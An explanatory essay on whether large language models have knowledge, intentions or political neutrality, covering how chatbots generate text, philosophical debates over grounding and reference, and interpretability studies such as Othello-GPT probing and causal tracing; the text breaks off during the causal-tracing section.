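# Whether large language models have knowledge, intentions or political neutrality

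## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what the three questions ask of it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. People who use them say that the chatbot knows a fact, wants to help, or leans to the left. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether any of these remarks is literally true, and so about whether LLMs have knowledge, whether they have intentions, and whether they are or could be politically neutral.

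A single exchange can raise all three questions. In an invented example, someone types "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" and the chatbot replies, "Most studies find small effects on employment, though economists still disagree, and some find losses among teenagers." Does the model know this? Does it intend to inform the reader or to persuade them? Does the reply favour a side? These questions are hard to answer without some idea of how the chatbot produced the reply.

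### From the prompt to the next word

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The minimum-wage question might become eight tokens, one for each of its seven words and one for the question mark. Other words are split into parts. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". The paper attributes the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry" to the network receiving these chunks instead of individual letters.

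Each token then becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers. At the start, the embedding for "wage" is the same whatever words surround it. The network passes the embeddings through many layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. For every token, the network calculates how much that token and each earlier one matter to it, as shares a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that add up to 1. It then forms the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, where each v is the information available from one position. The list for "wage" thus takes in information from "minimum", and the list for "jobs" takes in information from "cost". A small network then refines each list before the next layer. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call the updated lists contextual embeddings. The model uses the one at the last position to predict the next token.

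Much of the later argument depends on the difference between a network's weights and its activations. The weights are the numbers the network learned in training, and they are the same for every user and every question. The activations are temporary numbers, including contextual embeddings, that the network computes while it processes a particular text. Whatever the model learned about labour economics is somehow stored in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein look at the activations when they ask whether an LLM represents the world.

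From the final embedding the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The operator sets T, the temperature. The software then samples, drawing one token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the reply so far reads "Most studies find", and at T = 1 the candidates for the next token are "small" with probability 0.6, "no" with 0.3 and "significant" with 0.1 (leaving out thousands of others). At T = 0.5 the same scores give about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 1, one reader in ten would get a sentence that starts "Most studies find significant" and could not tell that the other nine got something milder.

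The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation until the reply is complete. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, distinguishes the bare model from the two loops around it. The bare model is only a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution. An inner loop samples from it repeatedly to make a reply, and an outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. The model produces behavior only when it runs inside these loops.

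### Where the weights come from

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, engineers run the network over text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words in total. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm compares them with the token that comes next in the text. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token, so the penalty is 0.51 if p was 0.6 and 2.30 if p was 0.1. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

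A collection of that size will contain journal articles on the minimum wage, but also newspaper editorials, campaign leaflets and forum arguments. For all of them, the penalty falls when the network matches the text, whether or not the text is true. This is one of the first reasons for doubt that Goldstein and Levinstein list. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably answer questions. Given only the minimum-wage question, it might well continue with a second exam question.

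Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers first train it further on examples of good replies. Then people, or other AI models, rate alternative replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts the weights to make replies like the highly rated ones more likely. For mathematics and computer code, developers can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. They also train many current models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. No program can check an answer about the minimum wage as it can check a sum, so the raters' judgement and the company's guidelines for them probably matter more on such a question.

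*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that an LLM "just" predicts the next token, so talk of its knowledge is silly. The argument overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Downes, Forber and Grzankowski, 2024) adds that nobody stops at the lowest level of description. People who call an LLM a "next-token predictor" have already moved one level up from "number cruncher", and their reasons for doing so are also reasons to consider going a little further. These objections seem right, but they only rebut a bad argument against attributing minds to LLMs and don't provide an argument for doing so.

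### From the model to the assistant and the agent

People talk to a larger system built around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some of those additions directly affect the minimum-wage answer.

The system prompt is a text that the company places before the user's first message. Early versions were a way to get dialogue out of a text predictor. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, describes a hidden opening that announces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI, followed by sample questions and answers for the model to continue. Today's versions run to many pages. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of its Claude models, tells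 the model to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics and to give a fair overview of existing positions instead. It also allows the model to decline to give a bare yes or no on a contested issue. If Claude gives a long, two-sided reply to the yes-or-no question "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?", these instructions may be as much the reason as anything in the weights. Outsiders can read only some of these instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and leaves others unpublished.

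Companies also have to decide which instructions take priority when they conflict. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's.

Another addition is retrieval, in which the software sends a query to a search engine and inserts the pages it finds into the text the model is processing. The next-token loop then runs as before, with the weights unchanged. Retrieval matters when a dispute is live. *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026), posted on 3 September 2026, re-examines two prominent publications that had found little or no effect of minimum wages on jobs. The instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) give June 2026 as the end of that model's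 reliable knowledge, so without a search its answer could not take the paper into account. The instructions also direct the model to mention web search where its information may be out of date.

Engineers use the word "agent" for a model combined with more tools and with software that lets it use them over many steps. An agent asked for a briefing on the minimum wage might search for studies, run a short program to compare their estimates, save notes to a file that serves as its memory, and then write the briefing. At each step the model produces text. The surrounding software treats some of that text as commands, runs them, and adds the results to the prompt. Philosophers use "agent" for something that selects its actions because they contribute to a goal, and whether any LLM-based agent meets that definition is a separate question.

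### Three questions about one answer

The everyday meanings of the disputed words are enough to start with. To believe something is to take it to be true, and to reason and act accordingly. To desire something is to want it to be true. An intention is a settled plan to do something, usually to get what one wants. To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the person must be right because of good grounds rather than luck. Someone who correctly guesses that Burundi lies south of Rwanda does not know it. Philosophers call believing, wanting and intending propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a claim, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment.

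Something can carry information without having beliefs. A thermometer carries information about the temperature, because its reading makes some temperatures far more probable than others, but nobody thinks it believes the room is warm. In 2022, Shanahan compared language models to an encyclopedia, which contains the fact about Burundi but knows nothing. So having correct economics in its weights does not settle whether a model knows any economics, and what else knowledge would require is disputed.

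The question about intention concerns the purpose of the reply. Shanahan points out that a person answering a friend intends to tell them something, given what the friend seems to want to know. In 2022 he denied that a simple LLM-based system had any such intent. Post-training complicates this a little, since it selects replies for their effect on raters, but a selection process can produce useful results without anyone inside it intending anything. If the minimum-wage answer has an aim, it might belong to the company, the developer or the user who asked, and not to the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and expressly not as one for its models to pursue autonomously.

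Something can be politically slanted without having a mind. A dictionary that defined a strike as "the holding of employers to ransom by their workers" would be biased against unions, whether its compilers intended the bias or copied the entry from an older book without thinking. Someone who is certain that LLMs have no beliefs or desires can therefore still find that their answers favour one party, and can measure by how much. Having beliefs and intentions doesn't rule out neutrality either, since a judge has plenty of them and may still treat both sides alike.

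Economists' summaries of the research on the minimum wage differ. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, from a left-leaning American think tank, reports a review in which most studies found no job losses or only small ones. UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026) reports that David Neumark and Peter Shirley gathered the US literature from the early 1990s to 2021 and that most of it shows lower employment after a rise, especially among younger and less-educated workers. These summaries can both be accurate. A study that finds a small loss counts as "little or no job loss" in one and as "lowers employment" in the other, and the Economic Policy Institute prefers studies of broad groups of workers to studies of teenagers. The invented reply mentions small effects first and teenagers last. Reversing that order would change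 the impression without making any clause less true. Whether either order is neutral depends on whether neutrality is judged by aims, procedure or effects on readers.

### The main positions

Grzankowski and colleagues contrast deflationism, the view that it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to LLMs, with inflationism, the view that at least some of these attributions are correct. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a deflationary paper, argues that if LLMs have implicit beliefs, those beliefs are only about statistical correlations between tokens.

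Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. A functionalist would say the model believes that minimum wages eliminate few jobs if some state inside it has that content and affects its reasoning and answers as a belief would.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, whatever its inner workings. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this test to LLMs by asking whether the models' replies are stable enough that we can best explain them as promoting goals.

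Grounding-based views hold that a symbol has meaning for a system only if something connects it to what it refers to in the world. Millière and Buckner trace this idea to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued in 1990 that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, since each definition leads only to more words.

Deflationism is a verdict about LLMs, while functionalism and interpretationism are theories of what it takes to have a mind. Someone could accept either theory and still reach the deflationist's verdict if they think LLMs fail that theory's test. The doubt about grounding is more basic. If "wage" in the chatbot's reply is not about wages, then the reply makes no claim about the labour market and so contains nothing for the model to believe or know.

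## Whether words learned from text can refer to things in the world

A model trained only on text has processed the word "wage" in many sentences but has never had any contact with an actual wage. According to two well-known arguments, its words therefore refer to nothing, or mean something only because people read them that way.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, present Harnad's dictionary argument as one about intrinsic meaning, the kind that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. It runs roughly as follows:

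1. A system's symbols have intrinsic meaning only if something connects them to things in the world, and relations to other symbols don't do that.
2. A symbol-processing computer handles symbols purely by their shape and has access only to their relations to other symbols.
3. So its symbols have no intrinsic meaning. The people who read them supply whatever meaning they have.

Harnad had in mind older AI programs, which followed explicit rules. An LLM computes with lists of numbers, and these aren't arbitrary in the way the old symbols were, because training gives words with similar uses similar lists. But the similarity between the lists for "wage" and "salary" is still a relation between lists of numbers, so Harnad's problem seems to apply to LLMs too.

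The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the second argument in 2020. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both speakers itself.

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate with it.
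2. A learner can work out that relation only with some access to what speakers are talking about, besides their words.
3. The octopus, like an LLM, has only the words.
4. So neither can learn what the words mean, however well it learns to predict them.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would be found out, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. LLMs now answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, so the prediction has failed. But the premises don't depend on it, because one can suppose that the castaways never notice the switch and still feel that the octopus has no idea what a coconut is.

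### Borrowed reference

Most people who use the name "Peano" never met the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and know little about him. Externalists hold that their word refers to him largely because of facts outside their heads. In Saul Kripke's version, summarised in Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), someone first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it, and other people then pick up the name from one another. As long as each person passes it on with its reference intact, the chain of use leads back to the thing.

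Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about Peano is a false sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the one thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that spelled the same sentence, they would have said nothing. Luke has no more experience of Peano than the ants do, but he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano himself.

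Common nouns behave similarly. Hilary Putnam pointed out that when people who can't tell an elm from a beech say "elm", they still refer to elms, because they defer to those who can. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, speakers on both planets believe the same things about "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

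Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the grounding argument is wrong about what a model receives. The words in its training text have histories of use, which may connect its "Peano" to Peano even if the model has no access to those histories. If so, the model's words might refer even if Bender and Koller are right that it never learns what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside whether the model itself, like Luke, refers to anything, and they don't claim to have settled whether a model belongs to a speech community.

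Kripke held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. If LLMs can't intend anything, their words fail this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be demanding. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, or Luke would have referred to Gödel, and it can't require thoughts about speech communities, because small children can refer to things. That leaves an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they treat it as an open question whether LLMs have even that.

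Other philosophers try to explain reference without this intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace it. The intention was meant to keep later use in line with earlier use, and engineers build LLMs to reproduce patterns of earlier use. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement altogether, arguing that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and that mechanical repetition can pass a reference on. Koch's answer seems good enough for "Peano" and "wage", since the aardvark case requires only continuity with earlier use. It helps less when a word's earlier uses refer to two different things.

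### The case that the outputs mean nothing

"Bat" has long been used for both a flying mammal and a piece of sports equipment. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye ask what determines which meaning the word has in a particular use. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually the sports equipment. Her listeners can see that, so they think she said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that's right, her intention determined the meaning, and neither the word's history nor her listeners' understanding could override it.

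Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from such cases to all words. Any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, with a different meaning in each, so even an unambiguous word needs a speaker who intends to follow the conventions of one of those languages.

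These intentions can be implicit. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and it is enough that the animal concept led her to speak. On this argument, LLMs have nothing comparable. The software that cuts text into tokens ignores units of meaning and gives "bat" the same numerical code whether it means the animal or the equipment, and training consists entirely of predicting tokens. A chatbot's sentence about bats would then have no more meaning than the ants' tracks.

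People do learn things from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation is that readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and choose the interpretation that makes it relevant and informative. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning". The reader can gain a true belief this way, and even knowledge, although nobody has told them anything.

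The argument about how models encode words is weaker than it looks. "Bat" starts with a single embedding, but its contextual embeddings can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This difference isn't an intention, but it could disambiguate the word, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye say nothing in the model can do. The appeal to token prediction is another instance of the redescription fallacy.

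The premise about intentions is harder to dismiss. Speakers' intentions do seem to determine what they say when they use ambiguous words or pronouns. It is less certain that this holds for every word, because a photocopy of a book means what the book means even though the photocopier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about photocopies because copying preserves a meaning the author's intentions gave the text. So it matters whether an LLM also preserves meaning.

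### Photocopies, libraries and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that words learned from text can refer to things in the world. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's proposal that LLMs are a cultural technology, like the library or the printing press, and call their version "bibliotechnism". On this view, only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions produce text with basic meaning. Copies have derivative meaning through a causal link to an original. For example, if a page about Shakespeare falls into a photocopier that is running by accident, the copies still refer to Shakespeare.

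LLMs often write sentences that nobody has written before, so bibliotechnism has to explain how a new sentence could inherit a meaning. Lederman and Mahowald work up to this from simpler programs:

- A program that copies single words at random produces words that refer. If it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke, and they judge that it would mean nothing as a whole.
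- A program that takes an existing sentence and swaps in another name might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably carries over the structure of the original.

On this proposal, LLMs carry over intelligibility from the text they are trained on. Carrying over grammar alone isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish.

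Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a language, English*, with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that LLMs respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But English* speakers would understand both the texts and the model's outputs, so the example changes what the text means without making it less intelligible. An externalist would expect the two models' identical strings to differ in meaning, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth.

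Borrowed reference and derivative meaning together make a decent case that a chatbot's text is about things in the world, but they imply nothing about the model that wouldn't also be true of a photocopier. In Millière and Buckner's account, Borg (2025) similarly holds that the outputs have ordinary linguistic content through their links to the community's usage, but that the model has no "original intentionality", meaning no capacity of its own to direct thoughts at things.

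Lederman and Mahowald themselves doubt that this account is complete, because models can make up names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to the French revolutionary Robespierre. Presumably no training text uses that name for him, so GPT-4 had no earlier use of it to copy. In a harder case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but left it to others to find out how reliably.

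They look for some other point at which human intentions could give the new name its reference:

- Raters express preferences during post-training, but models that haven't had this training can probably invent names as well.
- Developers may intend the outputs to be meaningful. A team that built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences would have no such intention, and the text would be the same.
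- Users may intend the name to stand for whoever the text describes, but a random process could by chance have produced the same prompt.
- Readers may fix the reference by how they understand the name. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, though a reader could equally well understand words that the wind had written in sand.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Attributing that intention explains what the model wrote and predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. Interpretationists hold that a system has an intention if attributing it explains the system's behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald offer this as evidence, not proof, that LLMs have intentions, and it should make anyone with some confidence in interpretationism more confident that they do.

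How much more is unclear, because bibliotechnists have a reply. Kripke allowed a description to fix what a new name refers to, and the text around "Marion Starlight" describes Robespierre in words with ordinary histories, so the name could get its reference from those words. Something must still make the text count as introducing a name for whoever fits the description, and that may or may not require an intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp thinks a more primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind might be enough.

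### Meaning as a place in a network

In Millière and Buckner's summary, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that meaning doesn't have to begin with reference, since "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful but have no clear referents. On their view, called conceptual role semantics, such concepts get their meaning from their connections to other concepts. Text contains a lot of evidence about those connections because people who have the concepts wrote it, so an LLM could learn them from text alone. The connections would have to exist among the model's internal states, not only in its text.

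The account works best for logical words. It says that meaning *and* by a word is being disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an AND gate in a circuit has the same structure, since it can output a high voltage exactly when both inputs are high, but its states needn't stand for any claims. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express something true or false, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Inferences also don't settle what "water" refers to, because people on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences but refer to different liquids.

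Millière and Buckner list other standard objections. If a concept's meaning depends on the whole network, a change anywhere could alter every meaning in it. It is also uncertain whether learned correlations between words amount to inferences or only imitate them. In Ned Block's original formulation, the network connected sensory input to behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

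Some inferentialists, who explain meaning by the inferences that a linguistic practice permits, would not mind that LLMs lack direct contact with the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) grants that the truths of the world reach an LLM only through the people who supply its training text and feedback, and treats truth and reference as internal to linguistic practice. This view removes the need to connect "wage" to wages, but Harnad was asking for that connection. Conceptual roles probably account for part of what words mean, but they do not answer his question.

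### A job that training could give to internal states

Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to Harnad within his own framing of the problem. According to the theories of representation they draw on, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying that information.

LLMs can meet the information condition indirectly, because people who interact with the world wrote their training text. Humans rely on indirect information too. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said and written, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

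The function condition comes from teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by the function it was selected to perform. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so kept hearts in existence. Some nerve cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. An account based on function can therefore explain such errors, which correlation alone cannot.

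Post-training can reward a language model for being right about the world, whereas success at predicting the next token depends only on the text. "Burundi lies south of Rwanda" and "Burundi lies north of Rwanda" are equally good English, but if the judges who compare answers always prefer the more accurate one, they will choose the first because of geography. Internal states that help to produce such answers survive this training because they carry information about the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that carrying it thereby becomes their function. The model needn't be reliable, since a state that leads to a false answer may be failing to perform its function. They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes give states this function too, because tracking the situation behind a text is often a more efficient way to predict it than memorising sentences. Models trained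 on board games give the clearest evidence of this.

If the argument succeeds, it would establish something about the model itself, but Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly don't claim that such a model understands language or has a mind. Lederman and Mahowald object that an account centred on post-training can't explain why base models' text seems as meaningful as that of post-trained models. The two accounts are compatible if a base model's text already has derivative meaning and post-training gives some of the model's own states a function.

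*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a deeper objection, arguing that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, not towards the world. Human judges reward answers they believe are accurate, so if they all thought that Burundi lay north of Rwanda, training would favour the internal states that led to that answer. When the judges are right, truth and opinion favour the same states, so it is hard to say which of them the states have the function of tracking. On contested matters, such as the effect of minimum wages on jobs, opinion seems more likely. Developers can avoid this problem where they can use a program to check the answers during training. The argument from post-training is therefore most convincing for facts that judges can look up.

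Philosophers also dispute whether a state's content should depend on its history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recalls Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of an ordinary person with no evolutionary or personal past. Classical teleosemantics implies that nothing in Swampman's head represents anything, which many find hard to believe, and Nicholas Shea's more recent theory relaxes the requirement of an evolutionary history. LLMs do have a history, because they are trained, and Goldstein and Levinstein count that training as a form of artificial selection, though they note that mutations in nature are random while training adjusts weights directly to reduce error. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers whether a model could represent the world because its internal states mirror relations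 among things in the world. Mirroring alone would not be enough, but the paper calls it a live possibility that text-based models represent the world in this way.

### Images and bodies

Many chatbots now process images as well as text, and some models control robots, but neither ability is sufficient to ground a model's words in the world. Harnad proposed tying symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this links one kind of representation to another and doesn't explain how the sensory ones come to be about anything. A model that takes in images may learn only patterns of pixels. If an LLM merely translates spoken commands for a robot's controller, the robot's movements don't give the LLM any new ability to refer to things. Images and bodies are also unnecessary if post-training on text can ground a model's words, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can.

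Having a body may matter when a model's training depends on whether its actions succeed. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out "vision language action" models such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these on images, language, and the robot's bodily states and movements together, and some internal states persist because they help the robot achieve the right result. This would partly answer the objection about human beliefs, since whether a gripper closes on a cup doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

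The same post raises the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. A state that persisted through training because it led to highly rated answers might track a mix of what is true, what people often repeat and what sounds careful, and English has no word for that mix. A chatbot's sentence could then be about wages, because its words borrow their reference from human speakers, while the state that produced it was about something else.

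## How facts are represented inside a model and read out of it

An LLM's activations are long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell what information they contain by looking at them. Researchers therefore use probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as their only input and learn to predict some feature of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but they can contain that information without representing the feature.

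### Three tests for a representation

Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. If it does, one explanation is that some state inside the model represents the subject as plural.

To find out whether a model's activations carry information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, researchers train a probe on labelled sentences, then test it on new ones. If the probe is nearly always right, the activations carry that information. But the model might not use it, so researchers also change the activations and see how the output changes. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of "I ate these", after which a model should treat "apples" as more likely than "apple". If editing the activations for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely,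 the model was using the information about number to choose the noun.

A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Whether a state is wrong depends on what it is supposed to track, as with the nerve cells that detect edges. For LLMs, this is usually explained by what training selected the state to do. Millière and Buckner suggest a way to check for such errors. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" from the activations, and shifting them to "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably misrepresented the subject. If the probe reads "singular" instead, the fault is more likely to lie later in the computation.

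### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known use of these tests involves Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written list of moves doesn't record each disc's current colour, because a disc may have changed colour several times.

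In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that start with one of the possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

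Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only weight the activations and add them up, were wrong at least 20% of the time, so the researchers concluded that the model did not encode the board in a simple way.

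*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) showed that OthelloGPT, a model trained to predict moves in Othello, represents the board linearly. The model encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes trained with these labels were more than 99% accurate. Earlier linear probes had failed because the researchers chose the wrong labels. A probe for truth or belief could fail for the same reason, even if the model encodes the information.

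Accurate probes can mislead too. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a sufficiently clever probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself, even if the model had never done so. Li and colleagues had addressed this worry by intervening. They chose a square and adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe read the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

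L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. The model's weights stayed the same. Li and colleagues repeated the adjustment in five successive layers because later layers tended to restore the original colour.

The model's predictions then suited the altered board, as they should if it used this representation. Over 1,000 test positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its predictions without the intervention averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it. Those boards can't have occurred in training, so memorised positions don't explain the result.

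Several networks show the same result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Many local rules

These experiments show that Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board, but they don't show how it computes that state. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, and no sign of a single compact procedure. According to one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong about B4 or C4, and later layers correct the mistake.

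Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. Short decision trees accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the model's probability for a given move fell more if that pattern made the move legal than if a different pattern did. For squares away from the centre, though, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of the targeted cases, compared with 0.76% of the comparison cases. The model must therefore have other ways of finding legal moves.

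Othello-GPT uses rules of thumb to work out a representation of the board, so finding those rules doesn't show that the representation is missing. In the comments on the post by Lin and colleagues, one reader notes that a standard circuit for adding numbers in parallel also looks like a jumble of local checks. Another points out that the obvious procedure for working out the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the model has only eight layers.

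A more serious problem is that a model can treat the same board differently depending on which moves led to it, which a coherent model shouldn't do. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that earlier work by Vafa and colleagues found this inconsistency in a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That version can predict a move after one sequence but not after another that produces the same board. The version trained on random games doesn't have this fault. The championship version was trained on only about 112,000 games, all by players trying to win, so its training data probably did less to separate the rules from the habits of good players.

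Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games. The total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises during a game but stays at about 7% or less. Linear probes on its activations can distinguish illegal moves from legal ones.

Millière and Buckner define a world model minimally, as a representation that preserves the structure of some domain and guides behaviour. Othello-GPT meets that definition, though its world is tiny and has exact rules. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that success in Othello is enough to show that LLMs model physical processes, because the game's rules, like a grammar, permit some moves and forbid others. They find better evidence in work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a general-purpose LLM.

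### Finding and editing a single fact

Researchers can also look for the place where a model stores one fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Goldstein and Levinstein list causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, among the methods for doing so. It compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

1. In the normal run, the model predicts "Paris", and the researchers record all its activations.
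2. They then add random noise to the embeddings for "Eiffel Tower", and the probability of "Paris" collapses.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but restore a single recorded activation, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Meng and colleagues repeated the third step for every token and layer. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, made a large difference. The small networks that refine the lists there seemed to contribute heavily to recalling the fact.

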